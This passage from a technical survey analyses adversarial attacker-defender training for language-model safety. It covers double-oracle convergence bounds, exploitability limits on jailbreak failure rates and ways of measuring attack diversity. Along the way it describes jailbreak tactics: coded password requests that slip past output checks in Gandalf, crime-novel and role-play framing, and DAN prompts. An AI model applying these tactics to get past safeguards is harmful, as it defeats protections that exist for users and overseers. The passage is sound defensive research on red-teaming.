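Feedback made the largest difference. The open-loop method failed at levels 5 and 6, while a method that stored only the latest program came fairly close to the full archive's performance, though the archive contained a wider range of attacks.

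Coverage alone was not enough to beat level 7. The archive held attacks that got past each of the four checks, but none that got past all of them together. Attacks that got past the reply checks did so by requesting the password in coded form, which the prompt checks could catch. Attacks that got past the prompt checks disguised the request but relied on the password appearing openly in the reply. To beat level 7, the model would have needed the right attacks together in one prompt, and would have had to combine them so that each still worked.

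Dharna and colleagues also had the model write new defences, which had to answer harmless questions correctly before they could enter the archive. Within ten attempts, every method, even the open-loop one, had produced defences that stopped all 18 attackers chosen for the test. Dharna and colleagues conclude that an automated loop would probably fix weaknesses as soon as it found them. However, the list of attackers was fixed, so the test gives little evidence of how long the fixes would last.

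### Whether new strategies stay new

In their other test, a chase between a fast car and a more agile runner, Dharna and colleagues had each method write 250 programs per side. The programs drew on several fields, including tree search, genetic algorithms and methods for tracking moving objects. The two methods that rewarded novelty covered significantly more of a map of program types than the other two. But the map used numerical summaries of the programs' code, and two programs with very different code can play the same way.

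*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measures the code and behaviour of programs separately. The programs compete in Core War, a game in which they share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. They are short and written in assembly. In each round, a MAP-Elites search uses GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite programs and looks for one that can beat all the winners of earlier rounds. The method does not solve a payoff table. Like fictitious play, it uses every past opponent, but the new program faces them all in one battle instead of one at a time.

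Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, but each one alone beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, so a response to one opponent was usually of little use against the others.

They then ran the full method from 96 different starting programs and tested the winners against 317 human-written programs not used in the search. Winners from later rounds beat or tied with more of these programs, even when each round used only the previous winner as an opponent. Using the full history of up to ten past winners instead reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the programs by 77%. Progress and cycling therefore occurred in the same runs, as Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem allows.

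Programs from separate runs also grew more alike in their scores against each of the 317 human programs, although their code stayed as varied as before. Some slowing within a single run is built into the method, because each new opponent is a smaller share of the total, but that does not explain why runs with different starting points moved towards the same behaviour. The effect was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

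For attacks on language models, the equivalent of such a list is an attack's row in the payoff table, which gives its success rate against each stored defender. As a pool grows, its new prompts can differ in wording while their rows become nearly identical. Measures based on text, such as Ma and colleagues' diversity bonus, could miss this. A developer who already has a payoff table can check for it by comparing rows, without running more tests.

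### What a prompted oracle gains and misses

With linear refinement, 20 rounds of Code-Space Response Oracles need at most $20\times(1+10)=220$ language-model calls to write and revise programs, plus any calls for summaries. The finished programs play without a language model. Hennes and colleagues also tested an agent that uses a language model to predict each throw. It did about as well overall as their best version of Code-Space Response Oracles, but it makes 1,000 calls in every match.

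People can also read the strategies. The rock-paper-scissors program with the highest average return combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move, one of which works out how the opponent is probably predicting the program's moves. A neural network with the same skill would be much harder to explain. If the pool contained attacks, a developer could read each one to see which weakness it uses.

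The comments in such programs are less reliable than the code. The poker program with the highest average return opens with a comment describing an adaptive "bravery" parameter that the code does not contain. Kumar and colleagues warn that the comments in their programs may also be wrong.

A more serious weakness is that a model tends to propose strategies from its training data. The competition winners that Hennes and colleagues used as test opponents also chose among many predictors, and they acknowledge that the training data probably included descriptions of strategies for the game. Search with feedback can improve on the model's first proposals. In Core War, whose language is rare in training data, a program written in one attempt beat 1.7% of the human programs on average, while the evolved specialists together beat 89.1%. But the search still starts from the model's proposals, and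 in Gandalf, feedback never produced an attack that beat level 7.

Bighashdel and colleagues note that PSRO's convergence depends on the oracle always having some chance of finding an improvement where one exists. A few failed prompts don't prove that no improvement exists. In the poker results, a single attempt missed improvements that longer searches found. With the same model and the same kind of prompt, the worst loss fell from 19.6 with one attempt to 9.8 with revision and 4.4 with evolutionary search.

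## Which formal guarantees survive with language models

The proof that double oracle finds an equilibrium assumes a finite game, exact payoffs, and oracles that always find a best response. The poker results show that a prompted model can fall far short of a best response. Language-model training meets some of the proof's assumptions, but sometimes in a way that makes the guarantee useless.

### Stopping after finitely many rounds

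McMahan and colleagues' proof that the loop must stop applies to any finite game, including one between language models. There are $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens, by the earlier count, and a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The proof guarantees that the loop stops by the time it has added all of these prompts and settings.

This guarantee is true but has no practical use for a developer, because the Gamified Red Teaming Solver ran for 15 rounds and no computer will ever run $10^{500}$ rounds.

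The simplest stopping test, which ends the loop when both best responses are already in the pools, also fails. Two reinforcement learning runs almost never end with identical weights, so every round would add a new model. A test based on exploitability avoids this problem if the developer can measure exploitability.

### How slow the loop can be

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs small games in which the loop's worst-case running time actually occurs.

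In one game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick $n-1$. Suppose both pools start with 0. The best response to 0 is 1, which earns two points, while any larger number earns only one. The best response to 1 is then 2, and the loop goes through every number in turn. Zhang and Sandholm have the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, so a game with 20 digits needs only a few dozen states but has $2^{20}$ numbers, about a million. Even from random starting numbers, the loop takes hundreds of thousands of rounds on average.

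Exploitability doesn't predict when the climb will end. In every round before the last, each player could gain two points by switching to the next number, so exploitability stays at four and then drops to zero. A developer tracking it would see no progress until the last round, even though the players improve in every round.

Exact best responses make this game slow. If each new number were chosen at random from those above the current largest, the climb would take about 14 steps on average. Safety training would be similarly slow if the most rewarding attack always got just past the latest patch. The theorem shows that the double oracle method doesn't rule this out, but not that real attacks behave this way.

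The result is more encouraging for a second game, in which one player picks a string of $k$ bits and the other tries to guess it. The only equilibrium uses all $2^k$ strings, so finding the exact solution takes exponentially many rounds. An approximate solution takes far fewer. After $2t$ rounds, neither player can gain more than about $1/t$ by switching strategies, so a developer who can tolerate a gain of 0.01 needs about 200 rounds, however long the string is.

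Conversations have a more favourable structure than the number game, because each sequence of messages leads to its own state, so the game forms a tree. For zero-sum games of this kind in which both players see everything, Zhang and Sandholm's lower bound requires worst-case starting strategies and worst-case tie-breaking. It also fails if the loop adds only strategies that improve a player's payoff by some minimum amount. They cite variants of double oracle whose number of rounds is at most polynomial in the size of the tree, but for a tree with $10^{500}$ branches that guarantee is as useless in practice as the first one.

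In practice, they report, the loop tends to need only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to list. One explanation is that many games have equilibria that use few strategies. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Double Oracle*, turn this into a guarantee for a variant in which both players update their mixtures after every round of play. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and final pools of $k_1$ and $k_2$ strategies, the players' average mixtures after $T$ rounds are within

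$$\epsilon_T=\sqrt{\frac{k_1\ln k_1}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{k_2\ln k_2}{2T}}$$

of an equilibrium. The size of the full game doesn't appear in the formula. But with 50 strategies in each pool, getting within 0.1 takes about 39,000 rounds, and the basic version looks for a new best response in each one. The pool sizes are also unknown until the run is over. Dinh and colleagues expect them to be small when the equilibrium uses few strategies, and their experiments support this, but they have no proof.

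### Weights as real numbers

Another way to avoid counting strategies is to treat a model's weights as real numbers. There are then infinitely many models, and the argument that the loop must run out of them no longer applies. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, prove that the loop still works under three conditions:

- Each player's set of strategies is compact, which for lists of real numbers means closed and bounded.
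- The payoff is a continuous function of both strategies, so a small enough change in either one changes the payoff only slightly.
- Both oracles return exact best responses.

For any tolerance above zero, the loop then finds an approximate equilibrium in finitely many rounds. Finding an exact one may take infinitely many, and in that case the mixtures may not converge. The theorem guarantees only that some subsequence of them converges to an equilibrium.

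Language models come close to meeting the first two conditions. If training keeps every weight within fixed limits, the set of models is compact. In a standard network, the probability of each token varies continuously with the weights, and so does the probability of a whole answer, which is a product of token probabilities. If messages have a maximum length, the expected payoff is a finite sum of such terms, so it is continuous too.

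Continuity fails when a model always writes its most likely token, because a tiny change in the weights can then change the first token and with it the whole answer. Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam with ordinary random sampling but tested its safety with the randomness turned off, so the continuity condition held for the game they trained on but not for the one they tested on.

Training cannot meet the third condition. In Adam and colleagues' one-dimensional examples, the oracle checked evenly spaced points along a line and took the best. Trying every combination of just two values for each of 7 billion weights would require testing $2^{7{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ models. Reinforcement learning instead makes many small improvements from one starting point, and may stop far from the best model.

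The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and Adam and colleagues note that exploitability can rise from one round to the next. With exact oracles, every round's bounds apply to the same game value, so the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far remain valid. The safest defender is the one from the round with the lowest upper bound, which may not be the latest round.

### Oracles that only come close

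Dinh and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for inexact oracles. If each oracle always comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible payoff, the loop converges to an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching. When such an oracle finds nothing better than the current payoff, the true best response is at most $\epsilon$ better. Exploitability is the sum of the two players' possible gains, so it is at most $2\epsilon$.

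It is hard to know $\epsilon$, because when a reinforcement learning run fails to find a better attack, the best attack might still be one point better or ninety. The weaker condition from Bighashdel and colleagues, that the oracle always has some chance of finding an improvement, is no easier to check. If that chance were 1% per run, it would take 299 failed runs in a row to bring the probability of missing an improvement below 5%. A developer can't afford to train a large attacker 299 times, and doesn't know the actual chance per run.

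One response is to use a weaker guarantee. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) defines a local equilibrium, since nobody can compute a global one over an unlimited set of prompts. The current attack must fail, and variations close to it must have a low average success rate. This is much easier to check, but an average of 2% can include one variation in 50 that works every time. The local condition also doesn't cover attacks in a completely different style.

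### From exploitability to a failure rate

If a developer did know the exploitability, it could limit how often the defender fails on any malicious prompt. Take a one-turn zero-sum game in which an unsafe answer costs the defender 1, a refusal always earns 0, and no answer to a malicious prompt earns more than 0. Let $V(p,q)$ be the defender's expected payoff when the attacker uses $p$ and the defender uses $q$. Exploitability is

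$$E=\max_{q'}V(p,q')-\min_{p'}V(p',q).$$

Now pick any malicious prompt $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that the defender answers it unsafely.

1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would earn 0. So the first term is at least 0.
2. The attacker could switch to sending $x$ every time. Unsafe answers would cost the defender $f(x)$ on average, and its other answers would earn nothing. So the minimum in the second term is at most $-f(x)$.

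Subtracting gives $E\ge f(x)$, or

$$f(x)\le E\quad\text{for every malicious prompt }x.$$

An exploitability of 0.02 would mean that no malicious prompt, including one that never came up in training, gets an unsafe answer more than 2% of the time. This bound also covers approximate equilibria, whereas Theorem 1 of Self-RedTeam describes an exact equilibrium, which no training run reaches. The bound applies to each attempt separately, so someone who sends the same prompt 100 times could still have an 87% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

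The bound depends heavily on the condition that malicious prompts earn nothing. If safe answers to them can earn up to $h$, the second step gives $V\le -f(x)+h(1-f(x))$, and the bound becomes

$$f(x)\le\frac{E+h}{1+h}.$$

At $E=0$, this limit is the share of unsafe answers that could occur at an equilibrium of Self-RedTeam's simplest game. With $h=0.25$ and $E=0.02$, the limit is 21.6%, and reducing exploitability to zero would only lower it to 20%.

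A defender that refuses everything passes the original test perfectly, so a developer would also want to limit unnecessary refusals. The two-part scoring in Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC* makes this possible. With the earlier illustrative weights, a perfect defender earns 3 points on every prompt. An unsafe answer to a harmful prompt scores 6 points less, and refusing a harmless prompt scores 2 points less. If a perfect defender exists, the same argument limits the rate of unsafe answers to any harmful prompt to $E/6$ and the rate of refusals of any harmless prompt to $E/2$. An exploitability of 0.12 points would then allow at most 2% unsafe answers and 6% unnecessary refusals. Requiring that a perfect defender exists again excludes cases where two people send the same text for different reasons.

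### What a missed attack does to the bound

All these bounds use the true exploitability, which requires the best attack among all possible attacks. Let $\hat U$ be the success rate of the best attack that the search found, and $\hat L$ the lowest success rate that the defender's training achieved against the attacker's mixture. A search can miss better attacks, so $\hat U\le U$. Training can miss better defences, so $\hat L\ge L$. Therefore

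$$\hat U-\hat L\;\le\;U-L .$$

Both kinds of error make exploitability look smaller than it is. The earlier example with three attacks and three defences shows how much this can matter. These are its success rates again:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| A2 | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| A3 | 30% | 30% | 20% |

Suppose the attacker's oracle cannot find A2, perhaps because it never writes encoded requests. The defender's oracle is still exact. Starting from A1 and D1, the loop now runs as follows, with all values in percent:

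| Round | Attacker's mixture | Defender's mixture | Lower bound | Reported upper bound | True upper bound | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | D1 | 10 | 30 | 80 | A3 |
| 2 | A3 | D1 | 20 | 30 | 80 | D3 |
| 3 | 1/4 A1, 3/4 A3 | 1/2 D1, 1/2 D3 | 25 | 25 | 60 | nothing |

In round 3, A1 and A3 both succeed 25% of the time against the defender's mixture. D1 and D3 both allow 25% against the attacker's mixture, and D2 would allow 40%. Neither oracle finds an improvement, so the loop stops and reports a value of 25% and an exploitability of zero.

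A2 succeeds against that mixture $\tfrac12\cdot80+\tfrac12\cdot40=60$ percent of the time. The true exploitability is 35 points. More rounds would not help, because the oracle would fail in the same way each time.

The result is also worse than using D3 alone, which was already in the pool and would have held every attack to 40%. The loop mixed in D1 because D1 does well against A1, but this exposed the defender to the one attack the search couldn't find. D2, the model that resists A2 best, never entered the pool.

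The lower bound remains correct because it depends only on the defender's oracle. The full game's value is 40%, which is above the bound of 25%. The upper bound, the one that matters for safety, failed.

If a developer knew that the search always came within $\eta$ of the best attack, and the lower bound were exact, the bound would become $f(x)\le \hat E+\eta$, where $\hat E$ is the reported exploitability. In the example, $\eta$ is 35 points. For Meta SecAlign, the standard benchmark attacks fell short of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search by 94 points. No theorem bounds $\eta$ for language models. Running several very different searches and keeping the highest success rate will bring the estimate closer to the truth, but the estimate is still a lower limit on how well attacks can do.

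### Errors from the judge and from sampling

Even a perfect search would measure exploitability in a game that the judge scores. Suppose the judge never flags a refusal and catches a share $t(x)$ of the unsafe answers to prompt $x$. The probability of a flagged answer is then at least $t(x)f(x)$, so the bound becomes

$$f(x)\le\frac{E_{\text{judge}}}{t(x)} .$$

If the measured exploitability is 2% and the judge catches 80% of unsafe answers to a prompt, the limit is 2.5%. If the judge catches only 5%, the limit is 40%. The guarantee doesn't cover a prompt that reliably fools the judge, so high average accuracy isn't enough. *MAGIC* counts answers that its judge labels "controversial" as harmful, which should catch more unsafe answers but also cause more false alarms.

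AdvGame's judge compares pairs of answers and doesn't give each one an absolute score. Paulus and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring answer $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference in reward, $R(y)-R(y')$. Adding 10 points to the reward of every answer to one prompt would not change these probabilities, so the comparisons can't establish that a refusal scores zero. The comparisons may be better for training, but a developer would need a separate test to turn them into a failure rate.

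Sampling error is easier to deal with, because more conversations reduce it. Suppose every cell of a payoff table is accurate to within $\eta$. An equilibrium of the estimated table then has a true exploitability of at most $2\eta$ within the pools. Exploitability is the success rate after the attacker's best response minus the success rate after the defender's, and each of those two rates is off by at most $\eta$. For the estimates in all $m$ cells to be that accurate at once with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to run

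$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\eta^2}$$

independent conversations per cell. For a table with 16 attackers and 16 defenders, an accuracy of two percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 11,500 conversations per cell, or 3 million altogether. That is expensive but possible. It does nothing about attacks that aren't in the table.

### Rewards that are not zero-sum

The second step of the bound on failures assumes a zero-sum game, where a prompt that hurts the defender has to help the attacker. *MAGIC* and Self-RedTeam break this assumption by adding small bonuses, such as one for putting private reasoning in the right format. Liu and colleagues argue that if the penalties for breaking such rules are large enough, the resulting equilibrium is close to that of a zero-sum game with the rules built in, but they don't calculate how close.

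Suppose a player's bonus can vary by at most $B$ points across strategies. At an equilibrium of the actual rewards, that player can't gain more than $B$ in the underlying zero-sum game by switching strategies, because any larger gain would outweigh the lost bonus. This gives a rough limit on exploitability in the zero-sum game, which is at most the sum of the two players' values of $B$. In *MAGIC*, only the attacker gets a format bonus. If it were worth plus or minus 0.1 points, $B$ would be 0.2, and with the illustrative scoring above, unsafe answers to harmful prompts could not exceed 3.3% at an equilibrium.

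AdvGame's rewards differ from a zero-sum game by much more. Suppose the attacker gets 1 for an unsafe answer to a harmful request and never less than 0. It currently earns $u$ on average, and its best switch would gain it another $g$. It could switch to any malicious prompt $x$, so

$$f(x)\le u+g .$$

At equilibrium $g$ is zero, but $u$ need not be, since the attacker can also get rewards by making the defender deflect harmless requests. The bound then guarantees only that no malicious prompt would give the attacker more than its current reward. It doesn't cover failures that the attacker isn't rewarded for causing, such as gibberish.

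The loop itself also has weaker guarantees outside two-player zero-sum games. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) extends it to this setting, but Zhang and Sandholm point out that even the restricted game is generally hard to solve when it isn't zero-sum. Bighashdel and colleagues note that the loop may settle on one equilibrium without exploring the others.

### How many defenders a mixture needs

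An optimal mixture could in principle need an enormous number of models. Two proofs from 1994 show that a nearly optimal one doesn't. Althöfer (1994), in *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations*, and Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, found the result independently. In Lipton and Young's version, payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has $n$ pure strategies. A player can then come within $\epsilon$ of the game's value by choosing uniformly from a list of

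$$k\ge\frac{\ln n}{2\epsilon^2}$$

strategies, where the list may contain repeats.

To prove this, suppose we draw $k$ defenders at random from an optimal mixture. For any one prompt, the expected failure rate of each draw is at most the game's value $v$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the $k$ defenders' average failure rate on that prompt reaches $v+\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2k\epsilon^2}$. The expected number of prompts on which this happens, out of $n$, is therefore at most $n e^{-2k\epsilon^2}$. If $k$ is larger than $\ln n/(2\epsilon^2)$, that number is below one, so at least one list of $k$ defenders has an average failure rate below $v+\epsilon$ on every prompt.

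For a defender facing the $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens, with $\epsilon=0.1$,

$$k\approx\frac{500\ln 10}{2\times0.1^2}\approx57{,}600 .$$

Doubling the length of the prompts only doubles the number of defenders needed. Counting only the $10^{100}$ prompts that might make sense, as in the earlier estimate, reduces it to about 11,500. Changing $\epsilon$ has a much larger effect. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 allows a failure rate ten percentage points above the optimum, and reducing that to one point takes 100 times as many defenders, or nearly 5.8 million for the original set of prompts.

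The number is an upper limit, and some games need far fewer defenders. In the three-by-three example, D3 is optimal by itself. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the defenders, because its proof relies on sampling them from an optimal mixture that nobody has. *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) replaces the random sampling with an algorithm for shortening a known mixture, so the optimal mixture is still needed.

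A small solution can also be hard to reach. The equilibrium of Zhang and Sandholm's number game uses a single strategy for each player, but the loop takes exponentially many rounds to find it. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2024) considers a player who may use at most $k$ strategies and shows that the best set can change dramatically as $k$ grows. The best set of three models may therefore include neither model from the best pair, so adding one model at a time, as double oracle does, is unlikely to be a practical way to find the best small set.

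The theorem also applies to the attacker, with $n$ now the number of possible defenders. For models with 7 billion 16-bit weights and $\epsilon=0.1$, it guarantees that there is a fixed list of about 3.9 trillion prompts on which every such model's average failure rate is at least the game's value minus ten percentage points. Lipton and Young call the equivalent lists for logic circuits "anti-checkers". So a fixed list could in principle be a reliable test, even for a model trained on it. The theorem gives no such guarantee for existing benchmarks, which have hundreds or thousands of prompts.

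### From a mixture to one deployed model

A developer usually wants to deploy one model, and taking the best response to the attacker's equilibrium mixture doesn't work. In the first example, with two attacks and two defences, either defence is a best response to that mixture. But an attacker that adapts to the deployed model succeeds 90% or 70% of the time, depending on which defence is deployed, compared with 50% against the defender's mixture.

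McMahan and colleagues note that in their robot game, every mixture of routes is equivalent to a single randomised policy. The same holds for language models. If $q_j$ is the weight on defender $\pi_j$, the policy

$$\bar\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_j q_j\,\pi_j(y\mid x)$$

gives every answer with the same probability as the mixture, so it has the same failure rate on every prompt. The simplest way to run it is to draw one defender at random for each conversation.

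A single model that writes one token at a time can reproduce this policy, but it can't just average the defenders' token probabilities with fixed weights. Suppose one defender always refuses a request and the other always gives a safe, useful answer. With fixed equal weights, the combined model might begin to refuse and then switch to the useful answer in the middle of a sentence. The correct weight on defender $j$ after the tokens $y_{<t}$ is proportional to

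$$q_j\,\pi_j(y_{<t}\mid x),$$

so once the refusal begins, all the weight moves to the defender that would have written it.

Distillation approximates the same policy by training one network on answers sampled from the mixture. Let $\delta(x)$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and the mixture assign to any set of answers to $x$. The network's failure rate on $x$ is at most $f(x)+\delta(x)$. Training keeps $\delta(x)$ small on typical training prompts, but an attacker will look for prompts where it is large. The network may also lack the capacity to imitate all the defenders. Because it is a new strategy with its own weaknesses, a developer has to restart the search for attacks.

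Lipton and Young avoid this loss by having the models vote. Suppose each defender only decides whether to answer or refuse, always makes the same decision on the same prompt, and the prompt's text determines which decision is right. If some mixture is wrong at most 40% of the time on every prompt, the theorem with $\epsilon=0.1$ gives a list of about 57,600 defenders of which fewer than half are wrong on each prompt, so their majority vote is always right.

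Running 57,600 models on every message is impractical, but the argument also implies a limit on mixtures. The committee is a single deterministic system about 57,600 times the size of one defender. If no system of that size can decide every 100-token prompt correctly, then no mixture of the smaller models can have an error rate of 40% or less on every such prompt.

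## Whether the attacks found keep growing or level off

An attacker's success rate usually flattens at some point in training. That doesn't show that the defender is running out of weaknesses, because growth in attacks can mean four different things:

- a higher success rate against the current defender
- more distinct types of attack
- a higher success rate against defenders that the attacker never trained against
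- a steady supply of new successes at a bearable cost in attempts or computing

These can move in different directions within one run. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, had GPT-4o extract strategies from ten papers about jailbreaks. Their attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, turned the strategies into prompts, analysed its failures, proposed new strategies and trained on its successes. The defender then trained to refuse the stored successful attacks, starting each time from its original weights to limit forgetting. It began as RR, a hardened model from 2024. After each stage, the attacker had eight tries at each of 100 new harmful requests, and a request counted as broken if any try worked:

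| Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | Outside defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | not tested | not tested | 39% |
| After round 1 | 73% | 4% | not tested | 57% |
| After round 2 | not tested | 9% | 7% | 60% |

Success against the current defender fell from 73% to 4% and recovered only to 9%. The number of prompts needed per broken request rose from about 11 to 89. But success against the outside defender, a model hardened by latent adversarial training, rose in both rounds. Fiction and role-play fell from about a quarter of the successful strategies to under 5%, and technical abstraction and indirect questions replaced them.

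Most of the measurable growth came in round 1. The rise from 57% to 60% is three requests out of 100, and the fall from 9% to 7% is two requests, so either could be due to chance.

### How to count different attacks

Self-BLEU, the simplest measure of variety, counts how many of each attack's words, or short runs of words, also occur in other attacks in the set. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which uses personas to generate attacks, takes 1 minus a single-word version of Self-BLEU as its main diversity score.

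Measuring diversity by shared words can mislead, as two pairs of harmless requests show. "Imagine you are a pirate and describe the weather" and "Pretend to be a sailor and explain a storm" both use role-play, but they share two words out of nine, so their diversity is 78%. "Describe the weather in French" and "Describe the weather in code" use different tactics, translation and encoding, but they share four words out of five, so their diversity is 20%.

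Embedding distance is meant to capture differences beyond wording. A language model turns each attack into a vector, and the distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that widely spread vectors do not necessarily mean varied attack styles. One reason, given by Damianakis and Psounis (2026) in *SoK*, is that ordinary sentence encoders group texts by subject, so twenty requests on different subjects can look diverse even if they all use the same trick. When they instructed an encoder to represent how an attack was built, the agreement between its clusters and their own classification was about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

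Clustering gives a count of types, but the count depends on the settings. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, had a model describe the strategies in every submission to a public competition. They grouped more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, then reduced these to 27 strategies with the help of another model and manual inspection. To find near-copies, they linked any two attacks with a cosine similarity above 0.8 and treated each connected group as a cluster. If attack A is just similar enough to B, and B to C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as

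$$2(0.8)^2-1=0.28,$$

so a cluster can contain attacks that have little in common.

A classifier with a fixed list of tactics avoids arbitrary clusters. If a share $p_i$ of the attacks uses tactic $i$, the effective number of tactics is

$$2^H,\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i .$$

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against a fixed defender by measuring the effective number of attack tactics, which is the exponential of the entropy of the tactic distribution. Two equally common tactics give 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives only 1.4. But the classifier assigns every attack to a tactic already on its list, so the measure can't count a new tactic separately.

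The number of types also depends on how finely one divides them. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack texts and sorted attacks by six mechanisms, such as faking the source of an instruction or making it hard to inspect. They regard the six as a hypothesis that a new kind of attack could refute. Even if the number of basic types levels off, the number of combinations found may not. Attempts in the competition used four strategies on average, and there are 17,550 ways to choose four from 27.

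None of these measures shows whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. Text can stay varied while behaviour converges, as happened with the Core War programs, so a developer also needs to compare each attack's success rates against several defenders.

### AdvGRPO's plateau

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system whose rewards level off while its attacks become narrower. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1. Without this head start, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. The two models then take turns training for ten steps each, and half of the defender's training requests are harmless.

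GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge. It rates how well the answer fits the harmful request ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$), each from 0 to 10. The attack reward is

$$\mathcal A=\frac{a(c+d)}{200},$$

and the defender gets $1-\mathcal A$. On harmless requests, the defender's reward is $ad/100$, which favours relevant, detailed answers. A second score rewards the attacker for staying faithful to the request, writing coherently and following the strategy in its instructions. The method rescales each score separately across eight attempts at the same request before adding them. Otherwise, a score that varied little between attempts would have almost no influence.

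The attack reward measures harm imperfectly. A harmless answer to a harmful request would still score $10(0+10)/200=0.5$ if it were relevant and fully detailed, so the defender would lose half its reward.

At first the attacker did well and the defender struggled. Their rewards then fluctuated as each adapted to the other, and converged after about 500 steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the defender from the point where the attack reward began to level off. They reasoned that with further training neither player would improve and the defender might overfit to the attacker's narrow range of attacks.

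The curves may also have flattened because the learning rate fell. Co-training lasted at most 500 steps and used a cosine learning-rate schedule. If the rate fell to zero at the end, as is usual, it was below 2.5% of its peak for the last tenth of the decay, so the models could hardly have changed much by then, even if weaknesses remained.

These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, the 2024 model that served as the defender:

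| Test | Original | Trained with 7B attacker | Trained with 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |

The DAN ("Do Anything Now") test consists of jailbreaks that people had shared online. The defender trained with the larger attacker cut the attack success rate by 75% on HarmBench but by only 39% on DAN. It also answered fewer of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks, 88.8%, down from 99.2%. Three shorter runs of the same method, at 300 steps each, gave similar average attack success rates on all four tests, so the defender probably made most of its gains well before the rewards converged.

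Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest the narrow attacks explain the weak result on DAN. Their attacker nearly always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The instructions may have contributed to this, since the attacker earned reward for following a set strategy. The experiments did not try training with several strategies.

The narrow attacks still worked on other models, so success against unseen defenders is poor evidence that the attacks are varied. After training alone, the 14B attacker succeeded with a single message 79.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 69.1% to 77.5% of the time against three models it had never trained against.

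### Why more random wording did not help

As the attacker trained, it became more certain about which token to write next. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent this in two ways. An entropy bonus rewarded uncertainty in the first five tokens, where an attack usually establishes its approach. On-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO) instead rescaled the updates to different tokens so that, taken together, they left the entropy unchanged. Each attacker trained for 200 steps against GPT-4.1 and then wrote eight attacks per request:

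| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus increased diversity by both measures. But Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that only the setting had changed, from a crime novel to a documentary, a screenplay or a training course. The attacks still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A stronger bonus made the text incoherent.

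A standard identity shows why this can happen. Let $X$ be the text of an attack and $Z$ its framing, such as fiction or translation. Since the text determines the framing,

$$H(X)=H(Z)+H(X\mid Z).$$

An attacker can earn a bonus for varied text by changing either its strategy or its wording. If it rewords the same crime-novel framing and the framing still works, it loses little reward. Most new framings will fail at first, so the attacker has a reason to vary its wording and keep the same strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward has to measure strategy directly.

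This comparison used a fixed defender, which can cause mode collapse by itself. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found the same narrowing with a defender that kept learning. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, earned reward only for success, and its instructions contained no list of strategies. Tava measured how much of its original variety it kept:

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

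where $d_b(u)$ is the average embedding distance between attacks on request $b$ after $u$ updates. Comparing attacks on the same request keeps differences of subject out of the measure. As a further check, Tava also compared attacks of similar length.

In this experiment, the attacks became less varied while their success rate was still rising. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, attack variety in three runs had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its original level, while success against the original defender had risen by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. Success against the current defender rose from about 4% early in training to 40% at the end.

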